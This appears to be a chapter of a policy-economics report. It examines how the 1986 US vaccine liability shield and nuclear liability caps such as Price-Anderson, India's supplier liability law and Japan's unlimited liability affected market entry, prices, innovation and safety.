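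## What happened when the United States shielded vaccine makers?

In 1986 the US Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits over childhood vaccines and created a fund to compensate injured children instead. According to *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023), by then only one company made polio vaccine for the American market and only one made the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR). Two made DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The polio and MMR markets therefore had the highest possible Herfindahl index, 10,000, and the DTP market had an index of at least 5,000. Congress feared that more makers would leave. The law offers a rare chance to see whether relief from liability keeps firms in a market and whether it attracts new ones.

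### The lawsuits

American vaccine makers once faced little legal risk if they made a vaccine properly and told doctors about its side effects. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) describes how this changed with *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* in 1974. A young girl in Texas developed polio after a county clinic gave her an oral polio vaccine. Wyeth had disclosed the risk in the package insert, and experts testified that she had probably caught a naturally occurring virus. A federal appeals court still upheld the verdict against the company because nobody had warned her parents. The judge saw a strong argument for making manufacturers bear such losses and recover the money through higher prices.

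In 1976, vaccine makers refused to supply a national swine flu vaccination programme without legal protection, because they could not get insurance at a price they would accept. Congress made the federal government the defendant in their place. The programme vaccinated more than 45 million people, and about one in 100,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By the end of 1983, the government had paid claimants more than $73 million. That was less than $2 per person vaccinated, but no insurer could have known this in advance.

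The next wave of lawsuits concerned the DTP vaccine. Parents alleged that its pertussis component had caused brain damage, a claim most public health officials doubted. Kim and colleagues report that between 1980 and 1984, suits against three DTP makers rose from 4 to 73 and the average sum claimed rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. Actual payments were far smaller, averaging about $420,000 in 2008 dollars for claimants who received money for vaccine injuries between 1980 and 1985, according to figures in Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*.

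### How an injured child gets paid

The 1986 law, the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, set up a no-fault programme that opened in October 1988. People usually call its tribunal the "vaccine court". A claim goes through these steps:

1. The family files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims, normally within three years of the first symptom. The defendant is the federal health secretary, not the manufacturer.
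2. A special master, an official who decides the case without a jury, compares the injury with an official table. If the table lists the injury for that vaccine and it appeared soon enough, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. A severe allergic reaction within four hours of an MMR dose is one example. For any other injury, the family must show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause.
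3. If the family wins or the government settles, the fund pays for medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death it pays $250,000. Congress set those two limits in 1986, and consumer prices have roughly tripled since.
4. The fund pays the family's lawyers separately, even in losing cases that meet a minimum standard.
5. The family can accept the decision, which ends its right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and go to an ordinary court under much narrower rules.

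About 60% of the programme's compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

This system wastes much less money on litigation than the old one did. Philipson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that, before the Act, manufacturers spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative expenses for each dollar that reached an injured patient. From 1989 to 2009 the fund awarded patients about $2.3 billion and paid lawyers about $140 million, or 6 cents per dollar of compensation. The 6 cents excludes the cost of running the programme, but including it could hardly close the gap. The average award was also more than twice the average payment before the Act, although the injuries may have been different.

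### Who bears the tax

An excise tax on each dose finances the fund. At first the rate depended on the damages the government expected each vaccine to generate. The tax was $4.56 on a dose of DTP but 6 cents on a dose of DT, the same vaccine without the pertussis component. A 1997 law replaced these rates with 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a dose of MMR now carries a tax of $2.25.

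The manufacturer pays this tax to the Treasury and recovers at least part of it from buyers. Because schools require most childhood vaccines, a slightly higher price deters few families, so buyers probably bear most of the tax. The largest buyer is the federal government, so taxpayers bear some of the burden. Families pay the rest, largely through health insurance premiums.

Under both sets of rates, a careless manufacturer paid the same tax as a careful one selling the same vaccine. The fund therefore compensates victims without giving a company any financial reason to improve its product. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as regulators, customers or the remaining lawsuits.

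The Supreme Court narrowed those lawsuits in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she began having seizures within a day of a DTP dose. After the vaccine court rejected her claim, her parents sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. The Court ruled against them six to two, holding that the Act pre-empts (overrides) every state-law claim over a vaccine's design. Families can still bring other claims, such as over a contaminated batch. For the 23 years before this ruling, manufacturers could not be sure how much protection they had.

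### Prices and missed vaccinations

Comparing the prices of DTP and DT gives a simple estimate of what lawsuits added to a vaccine's price. The two vaccines differ in DTP's pertussis component, which costs very little to make and was the target of most of the litigation. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents, and the gap barely changed until 1982. Then the price of DTP rose sharply. Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, treated the new gap as the cost of liability and attributed up to 90% of DTP's price to liability.

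Some of that gap may have been profit, because the DTP makers that stayed in the market could charge more as others left. But prices also moved in the expected direction once the Act took effect. Philipson and colleagues found that the price of DTP, excluding the tax, fell 34% between 1988 and 1995, from $11.78 to $7.73 in 2008 dollars. Including the tax gave similar results. MMR and the separate vaccines for measles, mumps and rubella also became cheaper. DT and oral polio vaccine did not, but the government expected much smaller damages from them relative to their prices.

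As in the entry model, a higher price need not hurt buyers who value the compensation that comes with it. Manning (1996), in *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers?*, tested whether parents valued this compensation when it came with vaccines, and found that they seemed to place no value on the right to sue. Liability did not increase demand for immunisation and may have reduced it. His best estimate is that by 1985 the change in liability had left about 1 million fewer children properly immunised with DTP and polio vaccines.

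That number is less certain than the price increase, because the lawsuits coincided with a public scare about DTP that would have kept some parents away at any price. Still, a family that did not expect an injury had little reason to pay several dollars more for the chance to sue over one.

### Did lawsuits drive the makers out?

Many people at the time thought liability was driving vaccine makers out of the market. *Vaccines and Product Liability* (Regulation, 1985) argued that liability law threatened to make both existing and promising new vaccines unavailable. *Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011) counts 26 licensed manufacturers in 1967 and 12 in 2002, but much of the decline came before the DTP lawsuits, and it continued after the Act.

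Danzon and Pereira assembled records of 241 vaccine licences issued between 1901 and 2003, of which companies had given up 179 by 2003. Only three of those withdrawals came before 1970. Many came between 1977 and 1981, when Dow Chemical, Pfizer and Parke-Davis left the business and Eli Lilly dropped 14 products. There were still few DTP suits in 1980, so they cannot explain most of these departures. The *Reyes* decision and a shortage of liability insurance in the mid-1970s might explain some of them.

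The study then estimated how different conditions changed the chance that a product would leave the market in a given year. Each additional rival selling the same vaccine raised that chance by about 3%, and a vaccine with no rival was less than half as likely to be withdrawn as one with competitors. Vaccines that the government recommended for everyone had a 60% lower withdrawal rate. Coverage by the compensation programme had no statistically significant effect.

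Withdrawals were much rarer before 1966, but liability was not the only thing that changed around then. Congress had tightened the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, in 1962. The federal government began buying vaccines in 1966, and an influential legal text endorsed strict product liability at about the same time. Danzon and Pereira could not separate the effects of changes that came so close together. Liability may have contributed to the withdrawals, but the dates alone don't show how much.

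They favour an explanation based on the cost of making vaccines. A company has to pay for trials, a licensed factory and whole batches before it sells any doses. Each additional dose then costs little, and unsold doses soon expire. If several firms sell similar vaccines to a few large buyers, the firms cut prices until most cannot recover their investment, as in the earlier model of pure price competition. Until 1993 the federal government made this worse by awarding its entire order to the lowest bidder.

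The same pattern appeared in the market for flu vaccine, where the government bought little. The United States had four makers in 1999. After the FDA found violations at a Parkedale factory, the company quit in 2000 rather than upgrade, writing off about $45 million. Wyeth, also in trouble with the FDA, announced its exit in 2002. That left two makers of injectable flu vaccine. The number of flu vaccine producers rose from three in 2004 to five in 2010, after the government subsidised new capacity and recommended the vaccine to about 100 million more people.

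One of their comparisons is easier to reconcile with the liability explanation. Canada, France, Portugal and the United Kingdom had more suppliers of several vaccines than the United States, despite having smaller markets. Danzon and Pereira suspect that stricter American regulation kept some products out, but more frequent American lawsuits could have had the same effect.

### More doses, but few signs of new research

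Kim and colleagues studied vaccine production after the Act, using records on 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group it did not. Their protected group was DTP, children's DT, MMR and oral polio vaccine. They applied the same method to the expansion of Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, which began covering hepatitis B vaccine in 1984 and flu vaccine in 1993.

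| Estimated change per vaccine type per year | Liability shield | Medicare coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3.7 million more | 19.9 million more |
| Clinical trials | 1.4 more, but not statistically significant | 3.2 more |
| Price per dose | No clear change | No clear change |

Kim and colleagues conclude that paying for patients' vaccines had effects three to six times as large as protecting the makers from liability. But the two policies covered very different vaccines. When the researchers analysed each Medicare expansion separately, flu vaccine gained about 32 million doses a year, while hepatitis B vaccine gained only about 3 million, roughly as many as the protected childhood vaccines. Flu vaccine has an unusually large potential market because people need a new dose every year.

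The estimate for the shield has a more serious problem, because the comparison group includes separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which the Act also taxed and protected. Philipson and colleagues found that these vaccines' prices fell after 1988. If prices fell in both groups, comparing the groups would hide the drop, which may be why Kim and colleagues found no clear effect on prices. Their protected group also includes DT and oral polio vaccine, whose prices had much less room to fall.

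The extra doses are also hard to attribute to the Act. They appeared only from 1989, when federal advisers began recommending a second dose of MMR for every child. Combination vaccines were also replacing separate ones, which would raise MMR production relative to the comparison group without protecting more children. The shield probably helped keep vaccines available, but 3.7 million is an unreliable estimate of how much.

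The evidence favours higher demand as the main reason vaccine research grew. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, linked policies that increased the use of existing vaccines to a 2.5-fold rise in clinical trials for new ones. Finkelstein counted the 1986 Act among those policies, along with Medicare's flu coverage and a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, so the rise cannot be credited to the liability shield alone. Kim and colleagues studied the shield separately and found a significant rise in trials, of about 0.8 a year, only for vaccines with a single maker. They suggest that a monopolist could keep the savings from fewer lawsuits, while competing firms had to pass them on to buyers.

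Investors thought the shield was valuable. DeLong (2018), in *Can 'delitigation' transform an industry?*, found that when vaccine makers won a licence for a new vaccine or approval for another drug, their shares gained more after the Act than before. DeLong found no such change at drug companies that made no vaccines.

### Did vaccines become less safe?

If liability pushes firms to take care, removing it should make their products more dangerous. *Is de-litigation associated with a change in product safety?* (DeLong, 2013), an early version of the study, compared 8 vaccines licensed before the Act with 21 licensed after it. It divided each vaccine's reported adverse events by the population covered and found that the newer vaccines had twice the rate of the older ones. The published version, *Is "Delitigation" Associated with a Change in Product Safety?* (DeLong, 2017), again found a significantly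 higher rate for the newer vaccines and attributed the difference to the change in the law.

Philipson and colleagues made a similar comparison and got the opposite result. Using the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which has collected reports since 1990, they counted 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses for five vaccines from before the programme and 9.3 for eight vaccines from after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone can file a report, and nobody has to establish that the vaccine caused the illness. Reports can surge when a vaccine is new or in the news. The older and newer vaccines also protect against different diseases and go to people of different ages.

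These ratios can be misleading, as the vaccines DTP and DTaP show. DTaP, which contains only purified parts of the pertussis bacterium, replaced DTP in the 1990s because it caused fewer side effects. Yet Philipson and colleagues give 8.4 reports per 100,000 doses for DTaP and only 4.4 for DTP, probably because they counted children up to 2006 for both vaccines, long after DTP had left the market. Their method can't settle whether the Act reduced safety, because it makes the safer vaccine look nearly twice as dangerous.

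The history of DTaP is more informative. Japan had used vaccines of this type since 1981, and American companies adopted them after Congress shielded vaccine makers from most lawsuits. The companies may have done so because doctors and parents wanted a safer product, or because the government recommended it. Either way, they did not need the threat of a lawsuit over DTP's design.

Regulation may also have done much of the work that liability does elsewhere. A vaccine maker must show the FDA evidence from clinical trials, and the agency inspects its factories. Philipson and colleagues model a firm whose own costs would lead it to choose safety level s₁ under liability, while the regulator demands at least s₂. The firm provides whichever is higher:

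s = max(s₁, s₂)

A liability shield lowers s₁, the level of safety that liability encourages. If s₂, the level that regulators require, was already higher, safety does not change and the product becomes cheaper. If s₁ was higher, the product becomes less safe. The paper argues that s₂ was higher for vaccines, partly because companies seldom run more trials than the FDA demands. It draws the same conclusion for many lawsuits over drugs and medical devices, which are governed by different law from vaccines.

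Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected to this kind of reasoning in her *Bruesewitz* dissent. The FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but it does not require a company to adopt a better design once science makes one possible. She argued that if families cannot sue over design either, nobody is responsible for making sure that vaccines improve.

Monitoring after approval can catch dangers that trials are too small to reveal. In 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. Adverse-event reports soon pointed to a rare bowel blockage, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999. The reports were useful because officials treated them as a warning and investigated, rather than using them to estimate how often the vaccine did harm.

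### A stronger shield for emergencies

Congress went further in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. By declaring an emergency, the health secretary can protect those who make, distribute or administer vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures from most lawsuits. An injured person can sue only over wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, must meet a high standard of proof, and has to file in a federal court in Washington, DC. The protection covered the COVID-19 vaccines.

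Compensation under the PREP Act is weaker than under the childhood programme. Claimants must file within one year of vaccination, whereas the childhood programme allows three years from the first symptom. Health department officials decide claims, with no independent court involved. The PREP Act programme pays nothing for pain and suffering or for lawyers, and it depends on money from Congress because no vaccine tax supports it. Someone with a serious reaction to a COVID-19 vaccine could therefore receive much less than someone with the same reaction to MMR.

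The childhood programme has become more controversial too. *Restoring the Balance Between Children's Interests and Public Health* (Pakaluk, 2025), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, connected falling vaccination rates with concern about autism and the growing number of recommended vaccines. Research has found no link between vaccines and autism, and the vaccine court rejected all six test cases of the claim in 2009 and 2010. In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the compensation programme broken and promised to fix it. He can propose changes to the table of injuries, which would alter who gets paid, but only Congress can repeal the liability shield.

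In January 2026 the government announced that it would recommend 11 vaccines for all children instead of 17, and medical groups challenged the decision in court. Danzon and Pereira found that vaccines with a universal recommendation were much less likely to leave the market, which suggests that the cut could affect supply more than a change in compensation would.

### Few new competitors

The Act stabilised a concentrated market but did little to make it more competitive. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of firms making a protected vaccine rose by about 11%, a borderline statistically significant result. Vaccines in their sample had an average of 1.9 makers, so this amounts to about one additional firm for every five vaccines. They found no significant effect on entry. Their measure of exit is not useful because it records an exit in every year when the number of firms did not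 change.

In the early 2000s, five companies produced almost all routine childhood vaccines in the United States, and five of the eight recommended vaccines had only one supplier. Companies entered the market with new products, including vaccines against chickenpox and pneumococcal disease, but they rarely challenged an established vaccine with a similar one. The shield reduced the cost of being sued, but a newcomer still had to pay to run trials and build a licensed factory before it could compete on price with a company that had already done so.

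Besides raising prices, having so few suppliers meant that a problem at one factory could leave no other source of a vaccine. A Duke University study, covered in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Price to Avoid Vaccine Shortages, Say Researchers* (2016), found that a 10% higher price was associated with a 1% lower probability of a shortage. That suggests another reason for caution about the price cuts that followed the Act. They helped buyers but left manufacturers with less reason to maintain spare capacity.

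Merck was the only American supplier of the MMR vaccine when Congress passed the Act in 1986. The FDA did not license a competing vaccine, made by GSK, until 2022.

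## What did capping nuclear liability do to entry and safety?

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what the US nuclear power industry could owe the public for an accident. Congress meant it to guarantee money for victims and to persuade private companies to build reactors. Unlike the later Act that shielded vaccine makers, it leaves the industry responsible for compensation up to the cap.

### Who pays after an American reactor accident

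After a severe release of radiation, a reactor's owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describe where the money would come from:

1. Site insurance pays first. The owner of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.
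2. Shared payments cover the next losses. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor, which raises about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can lift the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total, including the site insurance, to about $16.3 billion.
3. Congress decides what happens above that cap. It has promised to take whatever action it considers necessary to protect the public, but the Act does not say where the money would come from.

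No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. A 2024 spending law extended the scheme for new reactors through 2065, and existing reactors stay covered for as long as they operate.

Bystanders have few other ways to protect themselves, because American property insurance excludes nuclear accidents. A family whose house became uninhabitable would depend on the scheme for compensation and, for losses above the cap, on Congress.

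The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. No accident has ever exhausted the site insurance, so no owner has had to make a shared payment.

### What the cap is worth

A cap subsidises reactor owners by the average loss they would otherwise have to cover. If an accident has a yearly probability p and does harm H, and the cap is C, the subsidy per reactor-year is

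p × (H − C)

whenever H is larger than C. Take a reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $200 billion accident, and a cap of $16 billion. The uncovered loss is $184 billion, so the subsidy is $18.4 million a year. A reactor with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts, running 90% of the time, would spread that over 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 0.23 cents each.

The nuclear industry has disputed that the liability cap is a subsidy. One of its representatives told a Senate subcommittee that the price of electricity already includes the cost of Price-Anderson cover. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in Regulation (2002), replied that this is true only of losses below the cap. He compared the protection from losses above it to a government paying a driver's insurance premium, which helps the driver even in years without a crash.

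But abolishing the cap would make owners pay only part of the $18.4 million. A company with $30 billion in assets and insurance could not pay the last $170 billion of a $200 billion accident. For that company, the cap removes at most $14 billion of liability, worth $1.4 million a year. The other $17 million would fall on victims or taxpayers with or without the cap.

#### Why the published estimates disagree

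Nobody knows the true probability of a nuclear disaster, so economists have tried to infer it. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, fitted a curve through the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of damage and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They used the curve to calculate the average loss above the cap.

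In *Capping Environmental Liability*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts. If an accident does $1 billion of damage, the insurers pay the first $160 million. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurers paid only when the total damage was below $160 million. That assumption attributed the entire premium to small accidents, which made accidents look more frequent than the premiums implied. Correcting the mistake cut the estimates by a factor of four to ten.

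The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, published in 2008, relied on government engineering studies of accident risk instead of premiums.

| Estimate | Cap at the time | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | About $7 billion | $21 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million |
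| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | About $7 billion | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | About $10 billion | $0.6 million |

*Amounts are in the dollars each study used.*

The estimates differ partly because Congress raised the cap sharply in 1988, and a higher cap leaves a smaller uncovered loss. Most of the remaining difference comes from the assumed probability of an accident. Heyes and Liston-Heyes used 8 in 10 million for the yearly chance of an accident costing at least $10 billion. The illustration above assumes a chance 125 times as high, which is why its subsidy is much larger even with a $16 billion cap.

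Premiums are a weak guide to these probabilities. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) had earlier calculated in *Preparing for the Improbable* that insurers were charging as if serious accidents were at least thirty times as likely as the regulator believed. The insurers might have feared more accidents, or they might have had high administrative costs. Heyes later called both sets of estimates, including his own, unreliable because they assume that insurers know the true odds.

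The Congressional Budget Office's figure of $600,000 a year doesn't match the accident it describes. A $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years costs an average of $15,000 a year. The office warned against treating its result as precise, and calculated that even a subsidy of $6 million a year would be only about 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

Canada capped nuclear liability at only C$75 million. Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimated the resulting subsidy under ten combinations of expert opinion about the worst possible accident, and their estimates ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million per reactor-year. The cap is a subsidy as a matter of arithmetic, but nobody has measured its size.

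### Why suppliers refused to build without protection

In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. Two years later, Time reported that American industry had committed more than $150 million to five atomic power plants but had not started building any. A General Electric vice-president told Congress that liability for an accident was the most serious problem facing the business.

Suppliers had good reason to worry about liability. A company that sold a reactor's pumps might earn a few million dollars from the contract and face claims for billions if a pump failed. Victims would also have reason to sue the richest company involved, even if the operator was more to blame. If every supplier had to insure separately against the same accident, they would use up cover that was already scarce. In 1956 insurers had to form pools because no single company could offer enough.

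Channelling deals with these problems by moving the liability to the operator. Abraham's *Nuclear Liability* distinguishes two forms. Under the American form, called economic channelling, a victim can still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance and the shared payments cover the cost. Under legal channelling, which an influential Harvard report proposed in 1959, the victim can sue only the operator. American companies wanted this protection for exports too, because Price-Anderson did not remove the risk of lawsuits in Europe.

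A supplier with no liability may sell worse equipment. The Harvard report answered that operators would choose suppliers with the best reputations. But operators, like other buyers, can judge suppliers only by the faults they can detect.

Channelling was partly meant to protect small component makers that could not survive a large claim. It also protected Westinghouse and General Electric, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected to in 1975. Four companies still ended up supplying nearly all of America's commercial reactors, so removing suppliers' liability did not create a market with many competitors.

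#### Did the cap bring companies in?

The best evidence that the cap encouraged entry is that utilities and equipment makers told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they would not take part in nuclear power without a limit on their liability. They had an interest in saying so, but a federal trial judge later heard evidence on the question and believed them, finding a substantial likelihood that Duke Power could not finish two plants in the Carolinas without the Price-Anderson Act. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that finding and upheld the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978).

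A liability cap can matter much more to a company's decision to enter than its average value suggests. Companies insisted on the cap, although estimates put the subsidy at less than 1% of the cost of electricity. Those estimates are averages over many years, whereas an executive in 1956 faced the chance that one accident would destroy the company. Insurers would not sell enough cover to remove that danger.

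The liability cap was not enough on its own to get new reactors built. American utilities ordered none for almost three decades after 1978, although the Price-Anderson Act was in force for most of that time. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that electricity from a new nuclear plant would cost about 30% more than electricity from conventional coal or gas, a gap that no liability cap could close.

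*Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) records that cover for new plants lapsed for several months in 2002 and 2003, and again from the end of 2003 until August 2005. Utilities ordered no reactors during these lapses, but they were not ordering any beforehand either, so the lapses don't show whether the cap affected entry. No study has measured how many reactors or suppliers the Act added.

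### India made suppliers liable

India took the opposite approach in 2010. Its new law made a nuclear plant's operator pay victims up to a cap of 15 billion rupees, but let the operator recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Parliament was debating the law just after a court had convicted officials of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary over the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands of people. Many Indians thought the punishment and the earlier compensation were far too small.

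India's nuclear operators were state-controlled companies with much less money than the largest foreign suppliers. As Abraham notes, making suppliers liable preserved access to their money. In theory, supplier liability also gave reactor designers a direct reason to prevent design faults.

General Electric said it would not build reactors in India under the country's liability law, and Westinghouse negotiated for years without signing a construction contract. The government tried to reassure suppliers with an insurance pool in 2015, but neither American company started a project. The six large reactors France planned at Jaitapur also remained unbuilt.

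Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, kept building in India and began work on four more reactors at Kudankulam after 2010. A state-owned supplier may be more willing to accept liability risk, especially when its government wants the project for diplomatic reasons. The American and French projects also faced disputes over cost and, at Jaitapur, local opposition, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. India's experience supports the claim that supplier liability discourages private companies, but it does not separate the effect of liability from these other factors.

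In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act. An operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone caused the damage intentionally. The Act also let private companies operate reactors and set liability caps that rise with a reactor's size, up to 30 billion rupees (roughly $330 million). Because these changes came together, even a rush of foreign orders would not show how much the limits on supplier liability had contributed.

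### Small reactors get a discount

Shared payments under Price-Anderson do not depend on how much electricity a reactor produces. After an accident anywhere in the country, a company would owe up to $165.9 million for a 1,300-megawatt reactor and the same for a 100-megawatt one. That is about $128,000 per megawatt for the large reactor and $1.66 million per megawatt for the small one. A company entering the market with a small design would therefore face a maximum payment 13 times as large per megawatt.

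Congress lets a plant with several small reactors count them as one for liability purposes if each has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and their combined capacity is no more than 1,300. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors, whose operator would owe up to $165.9 million instead of nearly $1 billion.

Reactors below 100 megawatts make no shared payments. Their owners need insurance of between $4.5 million and $74 million, depending on the reactor's size and the local population. The federal government pays for damage between that amount and $560 million. If the required insurance were $74 million, taxpayers could owe $486 million.

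These rules lower the cost of entry, but they also leave the owner of a very small reactor with less to lose. The rules may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed a faster licensing process meant for reactors of 100 megawatts or less, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework*, and the commission lists its financial protection rules among those it would amend.

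The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) announced a construction permit for a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. The reactor is large enough to fall under the shared-payment requirement.

### Does the cap make reactors less safe?

A company with one reactor owes at most $165.9 million beyond its insurance, far less than the $16.3 billion cap, and it owes the same whether the accident happens at its own plant or at one across the country. A cap weakens an owner's incentive to take care in the same way that having little wealth does, so this limited exposure would be a serious problem if liability were the owner's only reason to prevent accidents.

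A meltdown also destroys the owner's reactor, so the owner has a financial reason to prevent one even when its liability is capped. The clean-up at Three Mile Island was expected to cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what the insurers paid the public and their lawyers. The owner also had to borrow money to buy replacement electricity, and for years state regulators did not let it earn a return on the idle plant. Chief Justice Warren Burger relied partly on the risk of such losses when he rejected the argument that the cap encourages irresponsibility.

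A reactor's owner has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, which would destroy the reactor, but less reason to limit the harm once one has begun. A stronger containment building or a site farther from a city may save the public billions without saving the reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out that once damages pass the cap, the operator is not liable for any further increase. Decisions about containment and siting therefore depend heavily on regulation.

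#### Licensing and inspections

Burger also argued that the cap leaves the licensing process untouched. An American company needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval to build and run a reactor, and the commission can shut down an unsafe one. But regulators cannot specify everything an operator does. In a lawsuit over Canada's cap, the economist Ralph Winter cited a memo from Ontario Hydro as evidence that the utility had discretion over safety and considered the cost of improvements. He concluded that the cap made accidents more likely, but said that nobody could estimate precisely by how much.

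Insurers inspect plants too, and they can charge riskier ones more. Dubin and Rothwell reported in 1987 that a plant's safety record could lower its public liability premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. With an average premium of $800,000, the safest plant paid $400,000 a year less than the riskiest. That saving is modest compared with the $17 million that a single safety system could cost. Owners must also carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage on their own site. They buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, so one company's accident costs the others money.

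After Three Mile Island, the utilities added their own inspections by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years, grade it, and show the results to the utilities' chief executives. The mutual insurer uses the grades in setting premiums, so a bad inspection costs a utility money.

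INPO could not always force a company to improve. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government shut the plant down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The shutdown gave INPO's criticism much more force. INPO then sent a severe assessment to the owner's leadership, and the top executives soon left.

American reactors became far more reliable after 1979, with fewer emergency shutdowns and much more time in operation. The improvement followed new regulations, INPO's inspections, changes in insurance and, later, more competition in electricity markets. No study has separated the cap's effect on accidents from the effects of all these other changes, and disasters are too rare for a simple comparison to show it.

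The US government relies on penalties instead of liability for the companies that run its nuclear sites. It pays all the damages a contractor owes for a nuclear accident. According to Brown's history, written for a contractors' group, Congress refused to exclude even gross negligence from this protection. In 1988 Congress added fines and criminal penalties for breaking safety rules.

#### Do shared payments make owners watch each other?

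Every owner helps pay for a disaster at any plant, so each has a small incentive to care how the others behave. If one reactor has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster and a rival persuades its owner to halve that risk, the rival saves an average of about $8,300 a year per reactor it owns. The owners of all 95 reactors together save about $790,000 a year, and society saves $10 million a year if the disaster would cost $200 billion. The rival's saving is too small to justify sending inspectors to a competitor's plant, though the rival might contribute to a body that inspects every plant.

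The timing suggests that shared payments did not create INPO. Congress introduced them in 1975, but until the 1980s they were at most $5 million per reactor, which would make the rival's saving $250 a year. The utilities founded INPO only after Three Mile Island, which did too little damage to trigger any shared payments. The accident did bring stricter regulation and public opposition, which threatened every reactor owner.

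Dubin and Rothwell (1987) examined how shared payments affect an owner's safety spending by modelling how long a typical utility would wait to install equipment that cut its accident risk by a tenth. In the model, waiting saved money because the equipment would become cheaper.

| Maximum shared payment | Wait if all owners pay the same | Wait if installing the equipment cuts the payment by 30% |
|---|---|---|
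| $5 million | 3.81 years | 3.64 years |
| $65 million | 3.58 years | 1.65 years |
| $105 million | 3.43 years | 0.54 years |

In the model, raising everyone's payment by $100 million speeds up installation by less than five months. Rewarding the safer plants has a much larger effect, because under equal payments a safer plant still owes the full payment after an accident elsewhere. These simulated results depend on the assumed costs and accident risks. A Senate bill in the 1980s would have allowed payments to vary with a plant's risk, but Congress kept them equal.

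### When unlimited liability met Fukushima

Japan never capped its reactor operators' liability. Its law makes the operator alone liable, without limit and without proof of fault. When a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable for all the damages. The victims could not recover anything from General Electric, which had supplied the plant's first reactor.

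TEPCO could not pay the damages from the accident. The law had required it to arrange only 120 billion yen (about $1.5 billion at the time) of insurance or similar security for the plant, and its net assets before the accident were around 2.5 trillion yen ($30 billion). Damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

The threat of unlimited liability also did not lead TEPCO to protect the plant. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, far above the plant's defences, but the company put off building a higher sea wall. This shows that a company can face unlimited damages and still neglect a known danger, although one case cannot show that liability has no effect on how much care companies take.

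The government kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy. A new public body supplied money for compensation, which TEPCO must repay over decades, and in 2012 the state paid 1 trillion yen for majority control. Earth Track, a group that criticises energy subsidies, estimates that this financing is worth $3.6 billion to $8 billion a year to TEPCO. Taxpayers and electricity customers have borne part of the cost.

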